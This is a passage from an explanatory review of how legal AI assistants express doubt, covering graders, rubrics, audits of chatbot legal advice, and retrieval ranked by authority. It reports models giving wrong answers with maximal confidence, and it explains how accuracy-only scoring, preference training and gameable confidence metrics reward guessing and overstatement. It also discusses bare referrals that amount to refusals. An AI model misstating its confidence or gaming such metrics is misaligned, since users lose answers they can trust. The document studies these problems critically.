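To check the automated grader, o4-mini, Akyürek and colleagues had it and two experts grade answers to the same 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.60 between the grader and the experts, and was 0.59 between the two experts. The grader was about as reliable as a second expert, but the experts often disagreed on whether an answer met a criterion. The paper gives no separate figure for Handling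 Uncertainty, where disagreement could be greater.

GPT-5 Pro led the first legal scores, which are now out of date, with 50 percent on all the tasks and 37 percent on the hardest 250. The table shows selected scores from Scale AI's leaderboard in early December 2026.

| Model | Legal score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.3% |
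| GPT-5 Pro | 49.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1% |

These scores appear to cover all 500 tasks, since GPT-5 Pro's score matches its original result on the full set. The best score has risen by 11 points in a year, but some of the newest models do worse than GPT-5 Pro, and Scale AI doesn't explain why. Claude Fable 5.2 may have been at a disadvantage because it ran at a lower reasoning setting than Fable 5.1. The leaderboard gives only one legal score per model, so it can't show whether models have improved at handling uncertainty.

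### A rubric for authority and settledness

The same format could directly test whether an answer conveys how authoritative and settled its legal sources are. In this invented example, a grower in Ohio asks on 5 December 2026 whether the farm's pickle pickers are employees under the Fair Labor Standards Act.

Answer A reads: "The Act covers workers who depend economically on the farm. In *Donovan v. Brandel*, which binds federal trial courts in Ohio, the Sixth Circuit held that one farm's pickle pickers were not employees. A court could decide differently if your arrangement is different. Who controls when and how the pickers work?"

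Answer B reads: "Yes, your pickers are employees. The Act covers workers who depend economically on the farm, and *Secretary of Labor v. Lauritzen*, which controls in Ohio, held that pickle pickers do. The Department of Labor's 2024 rule is on the books until 22 January 2027."

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites *Brandel* as binding on federal trial courts in Ohio | +10 | 10 | 0 |
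| Gives economic dependence as the test | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| States that the 2024 rule is on the books until 22 January 2027 | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains that different facts could change the result | +9 | 9 | 0 |
| Asks for facts that matter to the test | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Presents *Lauritzen* as controlling in Ohio | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total, out of 38 | | 33 (87%) | 5 (13%) |

Answer A loses points only for leaving out the 2024 rule, which doesn't bind courts. Adding "I am not a lawyer and this may be inaccurate" would not change either score.

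An answer that said only "It depends, so consult a lawyer" would score zero, less than answer B. That ranking is hard to defend, since answer B misstates which case controls. If the rubric also deducted 10 points for presenting the outcome as certain, answer B would fall to −13 percent, below the empty answer. The weights therefore determine whether a confident error scores worse than useless caution, much as Demir's penalty k does for wrong citations. A rubric for a settled question, such as whether a New York employer may keep workers' tips, would also need to deduct points for presenting the law as uncertain.

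### What legal experts wanted assistants to say

In the wiretapping task, PRBench gives 8 points for predicting that the charge will likely be dismissed. Some legal experts would rather assistants made no predictions. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held workshops in August 2023 with 20 attorneys, law professors, law students and researchers. The participants considered realistic questions from people with legal problems, such as disputes over housing, jobs and family, and chose how a chatbot should respond.

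The experts could choose from seven strategies or write their own. The seven ranged from a content warning or refusal, through giving relevant information and helping the user work through the question, to recommending actions. Most votes went to the middle of the range. Recommending actions got few votes, and the content warning got none.

Participants distinguished legal information from legal opinion. A chatbot could say that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State, but it would be giving an opinion if it told a user that falling asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking could count as that offense. Four of the 20 participants supported a rule against estimating a user's chance of winning, which would prohibit both "60 percent" and "you will probably win".

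Even under that rule, an assistant could tell a user that the law is unsettled, because reporting past decisions counts as information. It could describe both pickle cases to the Ohio grower and explain which one is binding. It could not predict the outcome of the grower's own case, which is probably what the grower most wants to know.

Participants most often discussed having the chatbot ask follow-up questions, as lawyers do when they first meet a client. "So many facts are missing," one said of a sample case. The University of Washington published sample responses from the project. One begins "I am not a lawyer, but" and then lists privacy laws that may be relevant to a game developer. Another includes a question about whether the game is mainly for children. That question is more useful to the developer because the answer helps determine which law applies. But some participants worried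 about chatbots collecting personal details, and one thought that sorting facts and applying rules to them would start to turn the chatbot into the user's lawyer.

The participants didn't agree on everything, and those who used AI more were more open to detailed, personal answers. Their views date from the time of GPT-4, when chatbots usually refused to give such answers.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from 2023 to 2026 on situations from 65 US court cases about legal help from people without a law license. By the standards courts had applied in those cases, 58.4 percent of the responses contained legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Newer models gave such advice more often. They also seemed to refer users to a lawyer less often, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.077).

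Company policy may explain part of the increase. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, its written principles for Claude, included an instruction to prefer the response that "least gives the impression of giving specific legal advice". The company dropped that instruction in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, although the two models also differ in other ways.

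The audit measures whether chatbots act as lawyers, not whether their answers are correct. Its rubric for one foreclosure case treats giving homeowners specific authorities to support their claims as a violation. PRBench, by contrast, gives 10 points for citing *Glik*. A lawyer asked PRBench's question and can check the case, but homeowners also need to know which source controls. A chatbot that followed the audit's rubric could only tell them where to look for case law.

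Escher and colleagues also asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each. They found that chatbots gave advice without asking for essential facts. One attorney described very specific instructions from Claude Fable 5 as "worrying in its certainty", because the user would rarely succeed with them alone.

### Errors stated with high confidence

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, measured how often assistants are both wrong and certain. In early 2026 they gave three consumer assistants 60 questions on Indian contract law. Each assistant had to give a verdict, a supporting authority and its confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers then calculated a High-Confidence Error Rate:

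High-Confidence Error Rate = (wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or 10) / (all answers)

| Assistant | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-Confidence Error Rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI (in WhatsApp) | 19 of 60 | 19 | 31.7% | 9.1 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 14 of 60 | 9 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 of 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 9.4 |

Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 for every wrong answer, so users could not spot its errors from those ratings. ChatGPT had a lower rate of high-confidence errors mostly because it made fewer errors, since it also gave high confidence ratings to more than half of its wrong answers.

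An assistant can do well on this measure without becoming more accurate. If it always reported a confidence of 8, its rate would be zero, however often it was wrong. The paper also doesn't report what share of the answers with a confidence of 9 were wrong, which a user would want to know when deciding whether to trust one.

One of the 60 questions tested unsettled law. In 2018 India changed the rules on when courts should order someone to carry out a contract. The Supreme Court of India ruled in 2022 that the change did not apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that ruling in late 2024. A correct answer had to recognize that the point was now unsettled. Meta AI treated it as settled, with a confidence of 10.

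The prompt made that mistake more likely. It told the assistants to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and to provide "a definitive verdict", which discouraged them from calling a point unsettled. John and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have raised the confidence scores.

They also suggest that the assistants relied on older case law instead of the 2018 changes, because their training data contained so much of it. The scores offer little support for this, since each assistant got only one fewer right on the ten questions about the changes and related points than on the preceding ten, which covered damages and other contract terms.

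### Whether readers notice

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about their past experience with AI tools. About 79 percent had come across a fake citation from one. Those who had seen several rated how often they checked AI answers at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The students were not shown any of the assistants' answers, so we can't tell from the survey whether they would have noticed the errors.

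The researchers suggest that bad experiences teach students to check, though they note that the survey can't establish this. It is just as plausible that students who check more find more fakes, and that some who reported none had missed them. Looking for fakes also wouldn't have exposed Meta AI's error about the 2018 changes, because the recalled ruling is a real case.

People who use AI for their own legal problems may check even less. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI for legal advice. Most did not mention checking the advice. Owens and colleagues conclude that people act on it because it sounds like a lawyer's and reassures them. However, some may have checked without mentioning it, and people who post on Reddit are not typical of everyone with a legal problem.

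A minority compared the answers of several models, which is weak protection because models can give the same wrong answer. Others posted the advice on Reddit for comment before acting, where someone with relevant experience could at least see it.

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) compared AI advice with advice from lawyers in three experiments with 288 people, according to Robbie (2025). Participants could tell the two sources apart but still favored the AI's advice. A notice that says only "this is AI-generated" may therefore do little to make readers cautious.

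These studies don't compare different hedges on the same legal answer, so they can't show whether a reader takes "likely" to mean 55 percent or 90. Fore found that lawyers don't agree on what the word means either. A percentage is more precise, but readers could still misunderstand what it measures. In Cauble's survey of people reading tax guidance, many who may have misread it were confident in their interpretation.

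Until researchers test the wording on readers, an assistant should probably give the reason for its doubt alongside any word or number it uses to express that doubt. The grower can check whether the farm's arrangement resembles the one in *Brandel*, but not whether "60 percent" is right.

### When a hedge protects only the provider

A disclaimer can change a company's legal position without changing what the user learns. Escher and colleagues give an example from Texas, where a federal court found in 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for making wills and similar documents, was practicing law. The legislature then changed the statute so that software with a disclaimer no longer counted as practicing law, which protected the publisher but did not improve the wills.

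Some experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops objected to terms of use that leave users to bear any damages from wrong advice. Users can't tell from such terms, or from the notice on MyCity's chatbot, which answers to check.

A hedge is informative when it gives the user a reason to do something different. A grower who reads "A court could decide differently if you control when the pickers work" learns which fact to look at. Repeating that doubt in every sentence would add nothing and could hide the settled parts of the answer, such as the test of economic dependence. The federal officials who wanted short answers were right that readers have limited patience, which is a reason to drop the general warnings first.

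Some general warnings are useful, however. Workshop participants pointed out that chatbot conversations lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer, and that a court can order the provider to hand them over. A warning about this would be the same for every user, but it could stop someone from typing in an admission. Such a warning matters more now that chatbots ask for sensitive facts. An immigration attorney in Escher and colleagues' audit objected when a chatbot asked a user about arrests and overstayed visas.

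The timing of referrals also matters. In that audit, 22 of the 23 models referred users to a lawyer or legal aid less often in their second reply than in their first. In the foreclosure case, the second request was for help writing the court documents, when a mistake could lead to the couple losing their home.

"Consult a lawyer" can protect the provider or help the user, depending on what the assistant says with it. Many people who ask a chatbot can't afford a lawyer, so for them the phrase alone is close to a refusal. It is more useful if the assistant also names a legal aid office and suggests that the grower ask there whether the farm's control over the pickers makes its case different from *Brandel*.

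## Training models to weigh sources and state doubt

To tell the grower in Ohio which pickle case is binding and what could change the result, an assistant has to find the right source and report its doubt honestly. Developers can improve how it finds sources by changing how the system searches for and ranks documents, and improve how it reports doubt by changing what they reward in training. Researchers have tested search that accounts for a source's authority on legal questions, but much of the research on stating confidence honestly uses general knowledge questions.

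### Legal-R1

An ordinary search ranks texts by how well they match the question, so it can place a seller's blog above a statute. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for Chinese law that also considers which court decided a case. The system divides the work among three models, called the Lawyer, the Legal Assistant and the Judge, which are all versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

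The Lawyer reads the question and chooses whether to search statutes and official interpretations, search criminal cases, or stop. The Legal Assistant runs each search and returns the best results, and the Lawyer chooses again. Once the Lawyer stops, the Judge writes the answer from everything found. In one example, a user asks whether a friend who misses a court's 25-day deadline for repaying a loan will automatically go on a public blacklist. The Lawyer looks up the rule on blacklisting, sees that it depends on whether the debtor is able to pay, searches for how courts decide that, checks for exemptions, and finally looks for a case. The Judge then answers that blacklisting isn't automatic.

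The researchers trained only the Lawyer, which learned to imitate sample searches that another model had produced while working through legal questions. The training excluded the passages those searches retrieved, so the Lawyer learned how to search without learning to recite the statutes it found. This suits law because a memorized statute can go out of date.

In a second stage, the Lawyer tried eight searches per question and received a reward for each. The reward gave a weight of 1.00 to a correct final answer, 0.32 to finding evidence that supports the answer, 0.20 to writing good queries, and 0.08 to resembling the sample search. None of these terms specifically rewards reporting that the law is unsettled. The Lawyer also has no action for reporting that nothing suitable exists, since stopping means the evidence is sufficient.

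### How much the court's level counts

Legal-R1 gives each case a score for the court that decided it: 1.1 for a high court, 1.05 for an intermediate court and 1.0 for a primary or other local court. These look like multipliers, but the system adds the court score to a relevance score:

Base score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × court score

Here α sets the balance between the two. Pang and colleagues don't give its value, but with an invented α of 0.8, three cases might compare as follows.

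| Case | Court | Relevance | Court score | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Primary | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.840 |
| B | High | 0.78 | 1.1 | 0.844 |
| C | High | 0.76 | 1.1 | 0.828 |

Case B overtakes case A, but case C does not. The high court's advantage adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 points, which can offset a relevance gap of at most 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025. At an α of 0.5, it could offset a gap of up to 0.1. The paper describes the court score as "normalized". If that means rescaling the three values to run from 0 to 1, the advantage would be ten times larger.

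The court score probably changes nothing in most searches, because about 93 percent of the 53,277 cases in the collection come from the lowest tier and only 195 come from high courts. To show the user a range of outcomes, the system also deducts points from a case whose sentence is close to that of a case already picked, and this deduction could easily outweigh 0.02 points.

A larger bonus would not solve the main problem, which is that a court's level doesn't show whom its decisions bind. *Brandel* and *Lauritzen* both come from federal appeals courts and would get the same score, although only *Brandel* binds a federal trial judge in Ohio. An overruled decision would also keep the score it got for its court's level. The score makes more sense for Pang and colleagues, who use it only as a rough guide to a judgment's weight in China, where earlier judgments generally don't bind other courts.

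The user may never see the court's level either. The paper says each case summary includes it, but the printed instructions for the summary list only the facts, the reasoning and the outcome.

### Results on Chinese legal tests

Pang and colleagues tested the system on two large sets of Chinese legal tasks, LawBench and LexEval. The table gives the average of the sets' own scores and the grades of an AI judge, out of 100.

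| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without retrieval | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with ordinary retrieval | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with reranking added | 54.7 |
| Lawyer trained on sample searches, with reranking | 60.0 |
| Full Legal-R1 | 60.3 |
| Full Legal-R1 without reranking | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini without retrieval | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview without retrieval | 66.5 |

Ordinary retrieval accounts for most of the improvement, adding 28 points. Reranking, which includes the court score, lowered the untrained model's result by about a point and raised the trained model's by less than a point. No test isolates the court score, so the results don't show that ranking by authority helped. After the Lawyer had learned from the sample searches, the reward stage added only 0.3 points.

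Legal-R1 beat GPT-5.4 mini, but GPT-5.4 mini had to answer from memory. DeepSeek's much larger model, also without retrieval, beat both. That model was the AI judge as well and could have favored its own answers, but it also led on the tests' own scores.

Retrieval did help with outdated law. When asked for Article 14 of China's consumer protection law, the trained model without retrieval gave an old version that lacked the clause on personal information, while Legal-R1 gave the current text. But Legal-R1's collection holds only laws now in force, so it would be poorly equipped for disputes governed by older law, like those Huang and colleagues tested.

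### Filters for place and date

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a ranking method closer to what lawyers do. The system first discards documents that don't apply in the user's jurisdiction, weren't in effect on the relevant date, have since lost their force, or come from too weak a type of source. It then ranks the rest by similarity, authority, freshness and other features, and deducts for known conflicts or adverse treatment. If nothing survives the filters, or the best authorities seriously conflict, the system reports that it lacks a sufficient basis for an answer.

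For the Ohio grower, such a filter would remove *Lauritzen* and keep *Brandel*. This would prevent the worst mistake but could hide the disagreement between the circuits, which the grower's lawyer might want to use. A strict filter would also handle *Solem* poorly, because the Supreme Court narrowed that case but did not overrule it. Labeling a case "persuasive only" or "narrowed in 1991" would preserve more information than deleting it. Either approach depends on accurate records of each source's status, which even professional citators often disagree about.

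Counting citations is easier, but a count doesn't show whether a case is still good law. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system that predicts which cases a Canadian Federal Court decision cited. The system treats frequent citation by other decisions as a sign of authority, because courts tend to cite the same cases again. That is reasonable for predicting citations, but *Chevron* still has the thousands of citations it collected before the Supreme Court overruled it.

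### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Even with better search, a model can still guess instead of admitting that it found nothing useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual way of scoring models teaches them to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favor models that guess.

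On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

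The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means that p must be greater than L / (1 + L). To make models answer only when they are more than t confident, the test designer sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

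L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2.) If a model that is 90 percent sure answers, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 75 percent the expected score is zero, and at 60 percent it is −0.6, so the model should decline to answer at 60 percent.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They tested a simple safeguard in which four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. They report that stating the scoring rules gives developers a reason to adopt such safeguards.

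The models in that experiment answered general factual questions, and the safeguard may be weaker in law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times on most of the appeals that had divided judges, so asking it twice would rarely have revealed doubt. Stating a penalty may not be enough either, since quadrupling the stated penalty in Kim and Jung's mathematics test barely changed how often models chose a wrong option. A model may need training under such penalties before it responds to them.

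The scheme also handles open legal questions poorly. If a grader counts "the courts are divided" as "I don't know", the answer gets no points, even when it is the best possible answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete. A legal test would have to count an accurate report of disagreement as correct and penalize a claim of disagreement when the law is settled.

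### Rewarding an honest percentage

A penalty for errors teaches a model when to answer, but a user may also want to know how likely the answer is to be right. For that, researchers use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who states their true probability. The most familiar is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model's evidence supports a 70 percent chance that a court will find a worker to be an employee. The table compares three probabilities the model could state. The last column uses the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring it.

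| Stated probability | Score if employee | Score if contractor | Average Brier score | Average plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model that is right 70 percent of the time gets its best average Brier score by stating 70 percent. If the score used the plain gap between the stated probability and the outcome instead of the squared gap, the model would do best by claiming certainty, so a small change in the formula can train a model to exaggerate. In general, if the true probability is q and the model states p, the average Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

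*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to give both an answer and its confidence, with a reward that depends on whether the answer is correct and how well the confidence fits. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its real confidence in it. This earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, but it would earn 0.

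The closest legal test of such training is Demir's comparison of decision models on missing holdings. TypeSafe trained one of them, Jev, by comparing its probabilities with actual outcomes instead of people's preferences, and Demir was able to transfer its calibration to the small Qwen3-8B. But Demir also cites studies outside law where decision models' calibration changed with the wording of the question and Jev's confidence stayed high when it had no relevant information. A user who forgets to name the state could therefore get a confident answer.

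For disputed law, developers must still choose whether to score the model against the court's ruling or the share of judges on each side.

### Matching the wording to the doubt

People rarely want a legal answer as a single percentage. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. They propose testing behavior instead, by requiring the model to give the most useful answer for which its confidence is at least a threshold t. If it doesn't know the exact date, it might say "sometime in autumn".

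The home worker from the Department of Labor's example could get different answers at different confidence thresholds. A model that had to be 95 percent confident could say that the test is economic dependence and that a contract calling her a contractor doesn't settle the matter. If the model only had to be 55 percent confident, and was, it could add that a court would probably find her an employee. Researchers could then check whether answers at each threshold were right at least as often as the threshold required. They wouldn't have to interpret words such as "likely", but they would have to decide which claims in the answer to check.

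Training can also target the wording of answers. A developer could have the assistant write a full answer, have a second model act as the reader and estimate probabilities from that answer alone, and reward the assistant based on the reader's Brier score. Suppose an answer says that a deduction "should" be allowed, the reader model estimates a 90 percent chance, and courts allow such deductions only 60 percent of the time. The assistant would lose points and learn to use weaker wording or to mention the ruling against the deduction.

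That would calibrate the assistant for a simulated reader, but real readers may understand the same words differently. Developers would need to check whether the simulated reader interprets answers as real people with legal problems do, ideally by showing both the same answers.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, along with giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

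The document also ranks its instructions by how easily others can override them. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, the February 2025 version made "Express uncertainty" and asking clarifying questions guidelines, the lowest level. A user who demands "a definitive verdict", as John and colleagues did in their test on Indian contract law, could therefore override the instruction to express uncertainty. "Provide information without giving regulated advice" was at the developer level, so a company building a legal product could change it but an ordinary user could not.

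OpenAI updated the document again on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new version adds a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The second change is relevant to questions like the one about the fictional Judge Wilgarten.

Anthropic's constitution no longer tells models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice, so it matters more that their advice shows how settled the law is.

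These documents state aims that models don't always meet. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. A general instruction to express uncertainty also doesn't specify whether a point of law is open or which court's decisions to check.

### Obstacles to better training

Training a model to recognize unsettled law requires many examples labeled as settled or unsettled. Researchers tend to remove the unsettled ones because they are hard to grade. Both teams that tested models on overruled and weakened precedents did this, and Pang and colleagues likewise discarded training material that couldn't support a verifiable answer. A model trained on what remains will see few questions for which "the courts disagree" is the correct answer.

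Dissents, circuit splits and citation signals such as "but see" could supply some labels cheaply, though each is an imperfect sign that the law is unsettled. Lawyers could also write rubric criteria for uncertainty, which developers could use as rewards, but this would cost more.

Training labels also go out of date when the law changes. A model trained in 2024 to state without hedging that landlords in New York State generally had to accept housing vouchers would now be too confident, because of the ruling in *Commons West*. Retrieval can supply the new ruling, but the model also has to lower its confidence after reading it. Developers could train for this by giving a model the same question with sources from different dates and rewarding it for changing its answer only when the law has changed.

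Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, which may make the models less likely to state doubt when they should. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that this training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that using another AI as the grader makes the problem worse. The effect is plausible but not inevitable, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences has reduced false statements, including common misconceptions. Users can also complain about both hedging and overconfidence. In March 2026 OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, based on user feedback, reduced both unnecessary "caveats" and "overly declarative phrasing". Lawyers might choose differently from ordinary users, as the experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops did when they favored follow-up questions.

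A label can be right in one place and wrong in another, as the pickle cases show, so each label has to record the case, the court and the date. Covering every state and circuit would take a great deal of lawyers' time, and the labels would be of little use in China, just as Pang and colleagues warn that Legal-R1 could give invalid answers outside Chinese law. Rewarding a model for asking where the farm is, when the user hasn't said, would take much less work, because graders can recognize that as a good question without knowing each circuit's law.
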